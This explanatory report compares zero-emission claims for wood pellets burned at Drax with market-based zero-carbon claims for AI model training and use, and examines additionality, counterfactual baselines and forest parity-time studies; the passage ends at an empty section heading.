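# Wood pellets, AI data centres and additionality: can claims that computing is carbon-offset be audited?

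## What is claimed for wood pellets, and what is claimed for AI computing?

Wood pellets are short cylinders of dried, compressed wood fibre that power stations burn in place of coal. Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centres, large buildings full of computers that take most of their electricity from the public grid. Burning pellets emits carbon dioxide directly, while computing causes emissions at the power stations that supply it. Yet companies in both industries report zero or near-zero emissions, as the accounting rules allow. The figure comes from a convention about wood in the case of pellets, and from purchases of renewable electricity or carbon credits in the case of computing. Critics ask whether loggers would have cut the trees without the pellet trade, and whether the wind farms, solar farms and protected forests would exist without the technology companies' money.

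### The zero for wood

Drax, a former coal power station in North Yorkshire, generated about 5% of Britain's electricity in 2025. It was also the country's largest single source of carbon dioxide for the eleventh year running. It emitted 14.1 million tonnes from burning 7.5 million tonnes of wood, according to *UK's largest emitter Drax reports record emissions in 2025* (2026), an analysis by the energy think tank Ember. That is more than four times the emissions of the second-largest source, the gas-fired power station at Pembroke.

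Drax publishes the same quantity in its *ESG Performance Report 2025* (2026), which lists 14.085 million tonnes of biogenic carbon dioxide (carbon that plants took up as they grew and released when burned) as "outside of scope". Scope 1, which covers emissions from a company's own sites, is only 301,000 tonnes for the whole group, because the rules give burnt wood an emission factor of zero. Drax accordingly reports 13 tonnes of emissions per gigawatt-hour from its generating sites. Ember's average for chimney emissions over 2020 to 2025 is 940 tonnes per gigawatt-hour, against about 480 for gas. In its annual report, *Enabling a secure energy transition*, Drax describes itself as the UK's largest single source of renewable electricity, which is also true under the UK's definition of renewable.

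Of the 7.7 million tonnes of material that the station used in 2025, about 45% was sawdust and other waste from sawmills and wood industries. Another 35% was low-grade roundwood (logs), and 15% was thinnings, the trees that foresters remove to give others room to grow. The rest was branches, treetops, salvaged trees and a little non-woody material. Three quarters of the total came from the United States, and most of the remainder came from Canada and Latvia. Ember estimates that two other large British biomass stations, Lynemouth and Teesside, emitted about 2.4 and 1.2 million tonnes respectively.

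Drax also wants to sell power to AI data centres. *UK government rejects bid for biomass-powered AI growth zone* (Harrison-Broninski, 2026) reported a setback to Drax's hopes for a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in North Yorkshire.

### The zero for computing

Meta publishes each of its openly released Llama language models with a model card, a page describing how the company built the model and what it is for. The *Llama 3.1 8B* card, for the 2024 generation, lists training emissions of 11,390 tonnes "location-based" and 0 tonnes "market-based". Location-based figures use the average emissions of the local grid, while market-based figures use the contracts and certificates that the company holds. Meta explains the zero by stating that since 2020 it has "matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy".

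The Llama 4 card has the same two columns and nearly the same sentence. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, a review by a university research centre, quotes it in full, giving emissions of 1,999 tonnes location-based and 0 tonnes market-based. The earlier *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) instead reported 539 tonnes and stated that Meta's sustainability programme had directly offset all of it.

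| Models | GPU-hours of training | Reported emissions (tonnes) | Largest entry (tonnes) | What Meta claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 3.3 million | 539 | 70B: 291 | 100% offset |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 39.3 million | 11,390 | 405B: 8,930 | 0 market-based |
| Llama 4 (2025) | 7.38 million | 1,999 | Scout: 1,354 | 0 market-based |

(A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the specialised chips that train these models.)

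"Offset" and "market-based zero" are different claims. A company that claims an offset accepts that the emissions happened and counts a saving elsewhere against them. Under a market-based zero, the company is assigned electricity that had no emissions in the first place. The change of wording between 2023 and 2024 therefore changed what an auditor would have to look for, though both cards leave readers with the same impression. Llama 4 is no longer Meta's newest line. The company's developer site, *Llama 4*, now lists it below a family of models named Muse.

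Google has made a comparable statement about using AI rather than training it. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours and 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide. The emissions figure is market-based, meaning that it credits Google's purchases of carbon-free energy. Google's average for 2024 was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour by location and 94 after that credit. At the higher rate, the same electricity use and the same allowance of 0.01 grams for hardware and other direct emissions would bring the prompt to about 0.09 grams.

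Most developers publish less than this. Elsworth and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt in June 2025 without explaining the method. The French developer Mistral reported emissions of 1.14 grams for a typical reply from its assistant, based on a life-cycle assessment done with outside partners. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the paper on an openly documented model, gives what it calls a rough estimate of emissions, with 165.9 tonnes for the main training, 49.8 for overheads from sudden jumps in the model's error, and 4.2 for fine-tuning.

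*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers annually, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* names ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, that disclosed no energy, carbon or water figures for building their models. Google's paper on Gemini does not contradict this, because it leaves out training. Small developers do no better. Irani, in *AI model cards in carbon.txt and an AI Sustainability Directory*, counted about 2,500 models with an entry for training emissions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, or 0.09% of the total. Meta is thus unusual in printing the location-based tonnage next to the zero, which is partly why its cards are the ones people argue about.

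### Terms that both disputes need

The *counterfactual*, or baseline, is what would have happened without the action being judged. Analysts can estimate it but not observe it. For a tonne of pellets, it is what would have happened to the same wood if no pellet mill had bought it. A sawmill might have burned the wood for heat, it might have rotted, or it might still be a standing tree. For a data centre's solar contract, the counterfactual is how the grid would have developed if the company had not signed.

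*Additionality* means that a result would not have occurred without the purchase, subsidy or payment credited with it. New forest growth is additional to the pellet trade if landowners planted because of pellet income, but not if they would have replanted anyway. A solar farm is additional to a technology company's contract if the developer could not have gone ahead without it. Meta also makes a small additionality claim in its model cards. It writes that because it releases the models openly, others will not incur the training emissions. This saves emissions only to the extent that others would have trained a similar model themselves.

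*Attributional accounting* divides existing emissions among companies or products by a rule. The zero for wood is attributional, since the rule assigns the carbon to the accounts for forests and land. Both of Meta's columns are also attributional, and they apply different rules to the same training run. *Consequential accounting* estimates how total emissions change because of an action. For Drax, that would mean estimating how much more carbon is in the air because the station bought another shipload of pellets. For Meta, it would mean estimating which power stations generated more electricity because of the training, and how much fossil generation the company's contracts displaced.

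Three instruments come up repeatedly. A *renewable energy certificate*, called a guarantee of origin in Europe, is a tradable record that one megawatt-hour came from a renewable source. Drax holds British certificates for its own generation, and a data-centre operator can buy certificates to cover its consumption. A *power purchase agreement*, or PPA, is a long-term contract to buy a plant's output, sometimes at a fixed price. A cloud company might sign one with a wind farm developer. Drax's closest equivalent is its next support agreement with the government, which from April 2027 sets a price of £153 per megawatt-hour, in 2024 money, for a capped amount of generation. A *carbon credit* is a tradable claim to one tonne of carbon dioxide avoided or removed, measured against a baseline. The disputes over pellets and AI computing could concern the same trees if a landowner sold credits for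 sparing trees that a pellet mill would otherwise have bought, and an AI company bought those credits to set against its emissions.

Only the carbon credit is defined by comparison with what would have happened without the project it funds. A renewable energy certificate is valid if the megawatt-hour was renewable, whether or not the buyer's money made any difference to the plant.

### Fact, rule and effect

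There are three independent reasons to doubt one of these zeros. The reported quantities (tonnes of wood, megawatt-hours or number of certificates) may be wrong, the figure may not follow the accounting rule, or the action may not have changed emissions. Suppose a company uses 100 megawatt-hours of electricity and buys 100 certificates from a dam that has been running since 1960 and would have run regardless. Its meter readings are accurate and its market-based figure can properly be zero, but buying the certificates does not change emissions.

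Outsiders can only partly check the emissions figures on Meta's Llama model cards. Meta gives GPU-hours and a power rating of 700 watts per chip, which for Llama 3.1 multiply to about 27,500 megawatt-hours. The reported emissions of 11,390 tonnes therefore imply roughly 0.41 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a plausible factor for an American grid. Meta's first paper in the series, *LLaMA* (2023), used the US average of 0.385, deliberately disregarding the data centre's location, and arrived at 1,015 tonnes. The arithmetic is consistent, but 700 watts is the chip's rated maximum, and real consumption varies with the load. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that their estimate for Llama 2 left out cooling, networking, the rest of the server and the manufacture of the hardware.

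Stanford CRFM gave Meta its point for disclosing carbon but not the one for energy, because Meta does not state the energy in megawatt-hours. Meta's method is also unclear. In *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training*, on the Llama 3.1 discussion page, the Hugging Face user mrchrisadams pointed out that the paper Meta links as its methodology appears to be about Google. The Llama 4 total also has a gap. Meta credits the quality of Scout and Maverick partly to distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) from a much larger model named Behemoth, but the emissions table has no row for Behemoth.

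Ember notes that Drax first reported 13.3 million tonnes of biogenic emissions for 2024 and later revised this to 13.9 million. The increase was larger than the group's official footprint for that year in scopes 1 and 2, which was 546,000 tonnes. Scope 2 covers the emissions from making the electricity and heat that a company buys. The revision did not change that footprint, because the rules multiply biogenic carbon by zero.

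Whether a figure follows the rules depends first on which rules apply. Drax's main figure complies with the GHG Protocol, the most widely used standard for company emissions, and with the UK's emissions trading scheme, because both count burnt wood as zero. Its smaller, location-based figure is more unusual. Location-based emissions usually exclude a company's purchases of clean energy, as Elsworth and colleagues define them, but Drax notes that its figure applies certificates from its own generation and a zero factor for sites on the British grid. For Meta, compliance depends on whether it held enough valid certificates or contracts. The argument on the Llama 4 card is that the electricity used for a single training run is matched because all of Meta's electricity is. ConductAtlas' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure*, an entry from a service that tracks company documents, notes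 that the card does not describe how anyone verifies the certificates.

An audit normally covers facts and rules. The accountants PwC gave Drax "limited" assurance for 2025, which rests on less checking than "reasonable" assurance. PwC reported that nothing had come to its attention to suggest that the selected figures departed materially from the reporting criteria, which Drax's directors are responsible for choosing. PwC's opinion does not cover the 14,085 thousand tonnes of biogenic carbon dioxide or any estimate of what would otherwise have happened to the wood.

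The public dispute over pellets is almost entirely about their effect, specifically whether regrowth makes up for the carbon released and how many decades that takes. Ember, which wants biomass power phased out, takes its tonnage from Drax's own report and describes the zero rule accurately. Harrison-Broninski calls the rule a loophole, which is a criticism of the rule rather than an accusation that Drax broke it. Even a perfect audit of emissions from the chimney would not settle the dispute. Meta's zero figure can be doubted on similar grounds, but there is less information for checking it. Drax publishes the country and type of wood behind its pellets, while the emissions section of the Llama 3.1 card names neither a power plant nor a contract.

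## Why does burning wood pellets count as zero emissions, and when is that right?

The zero that Drax reports for burnt wood began as an accounting rule for countries. Under the UN's climate convention, governments submit regular inventories of their greenhouse gas emissions, following guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Each inventory has separate sections for energy and land. When loggers fell a tree, the country where it grew records the lost carbon in its land section. If the country that burned the wood also recorded that carbon in its energy section, the world total would include it twice. The energy section therefore counts carbon dioxide from burning wood as zero. Industrialised countries still report the quantity, but as a "memo item" outside the total.

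Suppose a tree grown in Louisiana is burned in a Yorkshire boiler and releases one tonne of carbon dioxide. The land section of the American emissions accounts shows a loss of one tonne and the energy section of the British accounts shows zero, so the total matches what reached the air. If a new tree grows on the same spot, the carbon dioxide it absorbs also belongs in the American land section.

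Both sides of the pellet dispute accept this arithmetic. Brack, Birdsey and Walker (2021), in *Greenhouse gas emissions from burning US-sourced woody biomass*, a report for the London policy institute Chatham House, want to limit subsidies to a few kinds of waste wood, but they think the rule makes sense for adding up global emissions. IEA Bioenergy's *The use of forest biomass for climate change mitigation* (2020), a reply to such critics from a research network under the International Energy Agency, maintains that the inventories contain no error.

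The IPCC's inventory specialists say that omitting these emissions does not imply any conclusion about whether bioenergy is sustainable or carbon-neutral. Global Environmental Forum (2023), a Japanese environmental organisation, quotes this from their answer to a frequently asked question. NRDC's *What the IPCC Really Says on Forest Biomass & Climate Change*, from an American campaign group, quotes a further line saying that even biomass thought to be sustainable cannot automatically be considered carbon-neutral.

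### From an inventory rule to a claim about the fuel

The problem began when legislators adopted the rule that burning wood counts as zero without the matching rule that counts carbon lost from forests. The EU's emissions trading law of 2003 requires power stations and factories to surrender a permit for each tonne they emit, but it does not cover forests. *Not carbon neutral* (Booth, 2018) quotes European Commission guidance for the scheme under which emissions from bioenergy are nevertheless "taken to be zero". National inventories should count this carbon under forests instead, but a power station's accounts have no forest entry. The station needs no permits for its wood, and in Britain and most of the EU it also receives payments for burning it. As Brack and colleagues point out, nothing obliges the company to ensure that anyone makes up for the emissions elsewhere.

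A second, physical argument for counting the emissions as zero is that the trees absorbed the carbon before they were felled and new trees will absorb it again. *Net land-atmosphere flows of biogenic carbon related to bioenergy* calls this an oversimplification and notes that burning biomass releases about as much carbon dioxide per unit of energy as burning coal. Birdsey (2018), in *Climate, economic, and environmental impacts of producing wood for bioenergy*, adds that nobody can guarantee the regrowth.

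Counting the memo items makes the fall in British and EU emissions smaller. According to Brack and colleagues, British emissions from burning solid biomass rose from 2.0 million tonnes in 1990 to 23.3 million in 2019. Over the same period, the country's energy-related emissions fell by 38% on the official measure and by 32% with all biomass included. For the 28 countries then in the EU, including Britain, they fell by 26% on the official measure and by 15% with biomass included.

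Timothy Searchinger of Princeton University and twelve co-authors made the best-known criticism in 2009. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped developed countries' emissions, and the trading laws that followed it kept the exemption for bioenergy but did not fully count emissions from land, even though counting them was the justification for the exemption. A company could therefore clear a long-established forest, burn the wood and record a 100% cut in energy emissions. Searchinger's group cited one model in which a strict worldwide carbon cap with this loophole led energy crops to replace nearly all natural forest and savannah by 2065. No such cap exists, so the projection is more useful for understanding the incentive than for predicting the pellet trade. The group proposed counting the emissions from burning every fuel, then crediting biomass for any carbon that plants took up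 because of its use, or for waste that would soon have released its carbon anyway.

In *Correcting a fundamental error in greenhouse gas accounting related to bioenergy* (2012), Haberl, Sprinz, Searchinger and colleagues argued that burning biomass adds carbon to the air just as burning coal, oil or gas does, if harvesting it reduces the carbon that plants and soils hold or slows their uptake. They would count only "additional biomass" as a saving, which they defined as extra plant growth, or material that would have decomposed rapidly if not used for energy. This is the additionality test applied to carbon in wood. A forest that was going to grow anyway cannot offset a power station's emissions, because its growth would have lowered the carbon in the air with or without the power station.

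### Where the carbon can drop out of the accounts

The UN's rule moves a tonne of emissions from the importer's energy section to the exporter's land section. This restrains emissions only if the exporter has a target that covers land and must cut other emissions to make up for the added tonne. IEA Bioenergy concedes that importers can outsource emissions in this way, and compares the practice with Europe's purchases of goods from Chinese factories. But China's energy section includes all the emissions from the coal used to make those goods, whereas a forest country may have no target for its land section.

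The United States, Canada and Russia, three of the largest wood exporters, either stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol or did not account for emissions in its second period. The Paris Agreement of 2015 brought in far more countries, but each writes its own pledge and may leave land out. Brack and colleagues cite an analysis of 167 pledges submitted by January 2019, of which 39 had no land-use target and only 27 had a separate one. IEA Bioenergy expected every party to the agreement to include land in its national accounts. Even if a country does, its inventory does not separate trees cut for energy from trees cut for timber, so outsiders cannot check whether the inventory includes the tonne burned in Yorkshire.

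Less obviously, emissions can also go uncounted when the exporter does have a target. Forests gain and lose carbon for reasons that go back decades, such as old planting programmes or fires, and governments did not want to be held responsible for those changes. Most of the countries with Kyoto targets therefore chose to measure their forests against a *forest reference level*, a projection of forest carbon under business as usual. Only departures from the projection count as emissions. If the projection already includes some cutting for energy, that cutting counts as zero in the land section, and burning the wood also counts as zero in the energy section.

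McKechnie, Colombo and MacLean (2014), in *Forest carbon accounting methods and the consequences of forest bioenergy*, worked through an example from Ontario, where loggers cut less in 2008 to 2010 than their average over the preceding ten years. The researchers assumed that harvesting for pellets would make up the difference, about 470,000 dry tonnes of wood a year, and that the baseline projected harvests at the old average. Total cutting then matched the baseline, so the land accounts showed no emission. With this baseline, pellets that replaced coal in an Ontario power station saved 70 million tonnes of emissions over a century, beginning at once. With a second baseline that left out the pellet harvest, the same pellets increased emissions for the first 37 years and saved 41 million tonnes over the century. When the pellets replaced gas, the second baseline gave an increase lasting 90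 years and a saving over the century of 2 million tonnes, compared with 30 million under the first.

Both baselines are counterfactuals. The first is correct if Ontario's sawmills would have returned to their old rate of cutting, and the second if they would not have. A reference level fixes the baseline by rule, and the government that gains from a high projection usually sets that level.

The EU has since narrowed this gap for its own forests. Its reference levels for 2021 to 2025 assume that management practices from 2000 to 2009 continue, so any later increase in cutting for energy counts as an emission. *Science-based approach for credible accounting of mitigation in managed forests* defends this kind of design because it does not presume that bioenergy is either good or bad. The scheme does not cover the American forests that supply most of Drax's wood.

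Brack and colleagues estimated that American pellets burned in the UK in 2019 caused 13 million to 16 million tonnes of emissions, almost none of which appeared in the UK inventory under this convention. Including them would have added 22–27% to the emissions from British electricity generation, or 2.8–3.6% to the national total. The estimate covers combustion, the supply chain, the growth lost when trees are cut, and the decay of roots and debris left behind. It does not subtract emissions from the fossil fuel that the power stations would otherwise have burned, so it measures what the inventory omits and would overstate the harm done by choosing pellets over gas or coal.

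### The net effect, and three cases

Working out that harm, or benefit, means comparing two histories of the same wood, one with pellet demand and one without:

N(t) = [L0(t) − L1(t)] + S − D

N(t) is the extra carbon dioxide in the air, in tonnes, *t* years after a power station burns a load of pellets. L0 is the carbon that forest, dead wood and wood products would hold at that time without pellet demand, and L1 is what they hold with it, both expressed as carbon dioxide. S is the emissions from the supply chain (felling, drying, shipping), and D is the emissions from the generation that the pellets displace. N(t) excludes natural uptake by the oceans. *Parity* is the moment when N(t) = 0, and the parity time is the number of years until then. Many studies call this the "carbon payback period", but Birdsey uses that phrase only for an earlier point, when regrowth and displaced fuel together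 make up for the carbon that was in the trees at harvest. Parity comes later because the uncut trees would have kept growing.

*The future of bioenergy* lists four things that complete accounts must include: supply-chain emissions, carbon lost when land changes use, the slow return of a harvested forest to its earlier carbon stock, and the growth that would have happened without a harvest. The last three belong inside the square brackets. The official figure of zero for burnt wood amounts to assuming that the whole bracket is zero.

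The following examples use invented figures. In each, the wood contains carbon equal to 1 tonne of carbon dioxide, S is 0.1 and D is 0.5. Since S − D is −0.4, parity occurs when the bracket falls to 0.4.

Suppose first that the wood is waste that a sawmill would otherwise have burned in a heap. The wood loses its carbon whether it is burned as pellets or in the heap, so the bracket is zero and N is −0.4 from the start.

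Now suppose the wood is branches and treetops that would otherwise have rotted on the forest floor with a half-life of five years. L1 is zero and L0 is 2^(−t/5), so N is 1 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 on the day of burning. N reaches zero when L0 has fallen to 0.4 tonnes, after 5 × log₂(2.5) ≈ 6.6 years.

Finally, suppose that the wood is a tree that would have stayed standing. Someone replants, and the gap in stored carbon between the two histories closes evenly over 60 years. The bracket is 1 − t/60, which reaches 0.4 after 36 years. (Real forests do not recover in a straight line.)

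| What would have happened to the wood | L0 − L1 after *t* years | N on burning | N after 20 years | Parity, one load | Parity, one load every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burned as waste | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | at once | at once |
| Rotted, half-life 5 years | 2^(−t/5) | +0.6 | −0.34 | 6.6 years | about 16 years |
| Stayed in a standing tree | 1 − t/60, until year 60 | +0.6 | +0.27 | 36 years | 75 years |

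The three cases differ only in the counterfactual. The pellets, the ship and the boiler are identical, and a meter on the chimney would give the same reading. The last column allows for a power station burning a new load each year. Savings from the old loads have to cover the initial excess emissions from the recent ones, which more than doubles the wait for a net saving.

Counting emissions as zero is right immediately for waste that was about to burn anyway. For the branches, it is wrong at first but nearly right after 25 years, when only 3% of their carbon would have remained if they hadn't been burned. For the standing tree, it is wrong for 60 years. These answers don't depend on D, because the zero concerns only the wood.

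Whether pellets beat the alternative does depend on D. The value of 0.5 is about what Ember's emission rates give for Drax against a gas plant. If the electricity that pellets displace became cleaner and D fell to 0.25, a single load would take nearly 14 years to reach parity for the branches and 51 for the tree. If the pellets displaced wind or solar power, D would be zero, and even burning the sawmill's waste would add a net 0.1 tonnes of emissions. Brack and colleagues therefore consider parity times against coal too short for countries that are giving up coal. IEA Bioenergy replies that stations can store wood and burn it when the wind drops, which helps grids take more wind and solar power. Both can be right, because the power that pellets displace depends on the hour at which the station runs.

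### Wood that would have rotted

Booth, of the Partnership for Policy Integrity, an American advocacy group, studied the kind of wood with the best claim to be harmless. Booth's spreadsheet model adds up the emissions from making, shipping and burning pellets, then subtracts what the same material would have emitted by the same date if left to decompose. The "net emissions impact" is the result divided by the total emitted. A ratio of zero would justify the official convention of counting the pellets as zero emissions.

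If one tonne of pellets is burned every year, emissions total 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide after ten years. If the wood would otherwise have rotted quickly (a half-life of 4.6 years), 14 of those tonnes, or 55%, are extra compared with leaving it to rot. If it would have rotted slowly (a half-life of about 23 years), 20 tonnes, or 79%, are extra. By year 40, these shares fall to 26% and 54%. Booth's abstract gives the ten-year result as 14–20 tonnes "for every tonne of pellets", which is easy to misread. One tonne of pellets accounts for about 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the 14–20 tonnes are the extra emissions from burning ten tonnes of pellets over ten years.

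These ratios show that counting emissions as zero is wrong for forest residues over the period in which governments want emissions to fall. Because the ratios do not include D, they do not show that residues are worse than fossil fuel. If emissions from the displaced generation were half of the pellets' total emissions, roughly as in the invented cases, Booth's fast-rotting wood would pass parity soon after year ten, and the slow-rotting wood some time after year 40. A review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, summarised by Brack and colleagues, likewise found parity times against coal or gas of 10 to 20 years for treetops, branches and needles, and of more than 50 years for coarse material such as standing dead trees and high stumps.

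Burning sawmill waste is usually better for the climate, since most of it would otherwise have been burned or put to short-lived uses. The exception is sawdust and offcuts that would have gone into particle board. Birdsey notes that a board can keep its carbon for decades, so burning the same material may take decades to show a benefit. The supply is also small, because mills already use most of the waste they produce.

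Booth doubted that American pellets were made mainly from residues. In industry data from late 2016, the mills' raw material was about 56% pulpwood (small or low-grade logs), 42% mill residues and only 1% logging residues. Booth suggested that net emissions at year 40 could be ten times as high for whole trees. Drax's wood for 2025 was a similar mixture, so no single parity time applies to it.

### Trees that would have kept growing

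The most cited figures for whole trees come from *Does replacing coal with wood lower CO2 emissions?* (Sterman, Siegel and Rooney-Varga, 2018). The researchers extended a climate policy model to track carbon through living trees, soil and the air, and fitted it to published growth curves for forests in the eastern United States. In their simulation, a power station generates a fixed amount of electricity in one year from pellets instead of coal, and the forest then regrows. The model tracks the difference in atmospheric carbon dioxide compared with burning coal.

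Carbon dioxide rises at first in every realistic scenario. When loggers thin an oak and hickory forest in the southern states, taking a quarter of the biomass, parity takes 52 years. When they clear-cut it, parity takes 82 years, although they fell only about a quarter as much land. Across the natural forest types in the study, parity after clear-cutting takes between 44 and 104 years. Existing pine plantations reach parity in about 11 or 12 years.

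Replacing natural forest with such plantations does not shorten the time needed to make up the lost carbon. Loblolly pine grows quickly but levels off at about 131 tonnes of carbon per hectare, compared with 211 for the oak and hickory. A clear-cut forest replanted with pine therefore never makes up the loss, even if nobody cuts the pines. Sterman and colleagues also simulated a tenfold expansion of American pellet power by 2050, followed by constant output. In the simulation, carbon dioxide kept rising for 56 years after the expansion ended and did not fall below its starting level until 144 years after it ended.

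Many of their assumptions favour wood. They assume that it always replaces coal, the most carbon-intensive fuel, that no fire or disease interrupts the regrowth, and that cheaper coal does not lead to more coal being burned elsewhere. Their assumption about efficiency favours coal. They have power stations turning 25% of the energy in wood into electricity, against 35% for coal, and with higher processing losses as well, wood emits about twice as much as coal per unit of electricity. McKechnie and colleagues assumed 33% for wood and 35% for coal. In the invented case of the standing tree, raising D from 0.5 to 0.9 to reflect a near-match with coal would cut the parity time from 36 years to 12. McKechnie and colleagues still found a parity time of 37 years for replacing coal, even with more efficient boilers, so low efficiency is not the only cause of the delay, but any comparison of two parity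 times needs to check the efficiencies assumed.

A larger reservation is that the experiment covers only wood from trees that would otherwise have stayed in the forest. The 44 to 104 years therefore apply only to the part of a pellet shipment that comes from extra cutting in natural forest caused by pellet demand, and the experiment doesn't estimate how large that part is.

Opinions also differ on whether a delay of decades matters. IEA Bioenergy points out that the IPCC has set no maximum payback period, and that many investments, such as railways, raise emissions before they reduce them. Sterman, Siegel and Rooney-Varga (2018), in *Reply to comment on ‘Does replacing coal with wood lower CO2 emissions?’*, tested the idea that only the long-run total counts by raising global emissions in their model for twenty years, then lowering them by the same amount over the next twenty. Although the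 total was unchanged, the planet's surface was slightly warmer through 2100, and the extra heat in the oceans lasted longer. The excess carbon has therefore already had some of its effects by the year of parity, when it has gone from the air.

### One stand or the whole forest?

A *stand* is a patch of trees that foresters manage and cut as a unit. Prisley, Gaudreault and colleagues (2018), in *Comment on 'Does replacing coal with wood lower CO2 emissions?'*, called many of the assumptions behind that study's main scenario unrealistic. The main dispute is over the study of individual stands. IEA Bioenergy argues that an analysis which follows a single stand from felling will always find a large emission followed by a slow recovery, because of where it starts. An analysis of the same stand that started at planting would show decades of uptake followed by a release. An estate that sells timber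 every year contains stands of all ages. While loggers cut one, the others grow, so the estate's total stock of carbon stays roughly level.

IEA Bioenergy also disputes the usual assumption that trees not cut for pellets would be left standing. It argues that landowners who planted trees to sell them would not keep them for a century if the pellet mill closed, and that most wood for energy is a by-product of felling for sawn timber. It adds that carbon stocks in the forests of the south-eastern United States are growing, and that pellets account for only a small fraction of the harvest there.

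Sterman and colleagues answer that growth elsewhere on the estate matters only if pellet demand caused it. Prisley and colleagues had argued that a growing forest would repay its carbon debt sooner, but in the model it took longer, because the felled trees would have kept absorbing carbon. Clear-cutting an oak and hickory forest at three quarters of its mature biomass raised the parity time from 82 years to 95.

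Suppose an estate has 60 equal stands, and the owner cuts and replants one each year, so the total stock never changes. That steady total is L1, the history with pellet demand. L0, the history without it, can't be inferred from L1. If the owner would have cut the same stand for the sawmill anyway, and the pellet mill takes only the branches, L0 is almost the same as L1, and the short parity times for residues apply. If the owner would have cut a stand only every other year without the pellet mill, the estate would have been accumulating carbon, and the gap between the two histories widens each year while the measured stock stays flat. IEA Bioenergy's statement that a constant stock means no net transfer of carbon to the air is true when the forest is compared with its state last year, but the formula compares it with what it would otherwise have been.

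IEA Bioenergy is nonetheless right that analysing one stand is too narrow, because pellet demand may also change what happens on land that never supplies a pellet mill. Higher prices could lead a farmer to plant trees on pasture, or a family to keep woodland it would have sold for housing, and either would raise L1. Sterman and colleagues agree that research should cover such responses but doubt that the responses are large or fast. If owners can meet new demand by cutting existing trees sooner, the price of wood will rise little and few people will have a reason to plant. Planting also costs money now for income decades away, and the new trees take up carbon slowly. IEA Bioenergy raises the possibility of better management but does not measure it, and Sterman's group did not model the wood market, so neither estimates how much carbon the region's forests would hold if the pellet mills had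 never opened, which is the figure the formula requires.

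## Does demand for pellets cause trees to be cut that would have been left standing?

Researchers have estimated in several ways how much carbon southern forests would hold without pellet mills. Some have asked local experts what landowners would do without a pellet buyer, then simulated the resulting forests. Economists model how owners respond to the price of wood, and other researchers compare forests near the mills with similar forests farther away. Their answers conflict, mainly because they disagree about how many more trees owners will plant, keep or tend when wood becomes more valuable.

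### Three mills in Louisiana and Mississippi

Drax's Amite, LaSalle and Morehouse pellet mills in the southern US can each make about half a million tonnes a year. In *When Biomass Electricity Demand Prompts Thinnings in Southern US Pine Plantations*, Buchholz, Gunn and Sharma (2021) estimated how demand from these mills changes the surrounding forest. They assumed that sawmill residues made up 20% of the wood at Amite and Morehouse and 50% at LaSalle, which has a sawmill beside it. The rest was pine logs of the size that pulp mills buy, from plantations owned by families and other small private owners. In *Bioenergy with Carbon Capture and Storage (BECCS)*, a follow-up that adds carbon capture at the power station, Buchholz and Pritchard (2026) gave the overall mix as 71% logs and 29% residues. They calculated that the three mills supply about 16% of Drax's pellets.

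*The Carbon Impacts of UK Electricity Produced by Burning Wood Pellets* (Buchholz and Gunn, 2019) had already examined the same mills for two environmental groups, the Southern Environmental Law Center and the National Wildlife Federation. The law centre, which opposes the pellet industry, also paid for the 2026 follow-up.

Small owners in the region planted pine expecting to thin it once, midway through its growth, and sell the small trees to a pulp mill. The sale paid for the thinning, and the remaining trees were left to grow for timber. But the region now has more pulpwood than the pulp mills need, and large timber companies have long-term contracts to supply those mills, so small owners often have no buyer. After consulting seven regional experts, Buchholz and colleagues concluded that without pellet mills these owners would mostly skip the thinning.

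In their baseline, owners therefore let the pines grow untouched for 25 years, then clear-cut them and replant. The pellet scenario is the same except that owners thin at year 15, taking between a third and a half of the trees. The researchers ran both scenarios for 40 years in the US Forest Service's growth simulator, starting from 1,174 inventory plots that represent 2.8 million hectares of plantation.

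The simulated forest gained carbon over the long run in both scenarios, but it held less throughout the 40 years with pellet demand than without it. After a thinning, each remaining tree grows faster, but the stand as a whole takes up less carbon. Thinning also slightly reduced the total volume of sawlogs, which left 2–8% less carbon in wood products. Owners thin anyway because money at year 15 is worth more to them than money at year 25.

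None of the mills' pellets reached parity with the British grid within 40 years, whether the comparison used the grid's 2018 emissions of 283 kilograms per megawatt-hour or its 2025 target of 146. Over the full simulation, electricity from the pellets averaged about 468 kilograms per megawatt-hour. LaSalle's pellets reached parity with gas after 31 years because of their high share of residues, while the three mills together needed more than 40.

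The claim covers thousands of owners but rests on only seven experts. Buchholz and colleagues find support in Howes and co-authors, who in 2016 considered more than 40 possible sources of North American pellet wood and judged only three likely, including extra thinning in southern pine plantations. The simulation does not count the benefit of thinning in reducing outbreaks of the southern pine beetle, a serious risk in these crowded stands. On the other hand, it leaves out hardwoods, which grow back more slowly.

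A more important uncertainty is whether the logs come from thinnings at all. By the study's figures, a hectare yields 38 tonnes of fresh pellet wood when owners thin it and 162 tonnes when they clear-cut it. The mills need 2.45 million tonnes a year from the forest, which would take 64,000 hectares of thinning or 15,000 hectares of clear-cutting. On a 25-year rotation, owners would clear-cut about 112,000 hectares a year with or without pellets. If the mills bought mostly small logs from those clear-cuts, their demand would cause little extra cutting, and the counterfactual would be what would otherwise have happened to the logs. Drax's breakdown for 2025 separates thinnings from low-grade roundwood, but it does not show which of those trees owners would have cut anyway.

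Dale and colleagues (2017), in *How is wood-based pellet production affecting forest conditions in the southeastern United States?*, describe part of the supply as timber that pulp mills would have bought if they had not closed. Cutting this timber for pellets can be additional even if it only returns the harvest to its 1990s level. The pulp mills did not close because of pellets, so without the pellet trade they would still be shut and the trees would probably still be growing.

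### Owners who plant for the market

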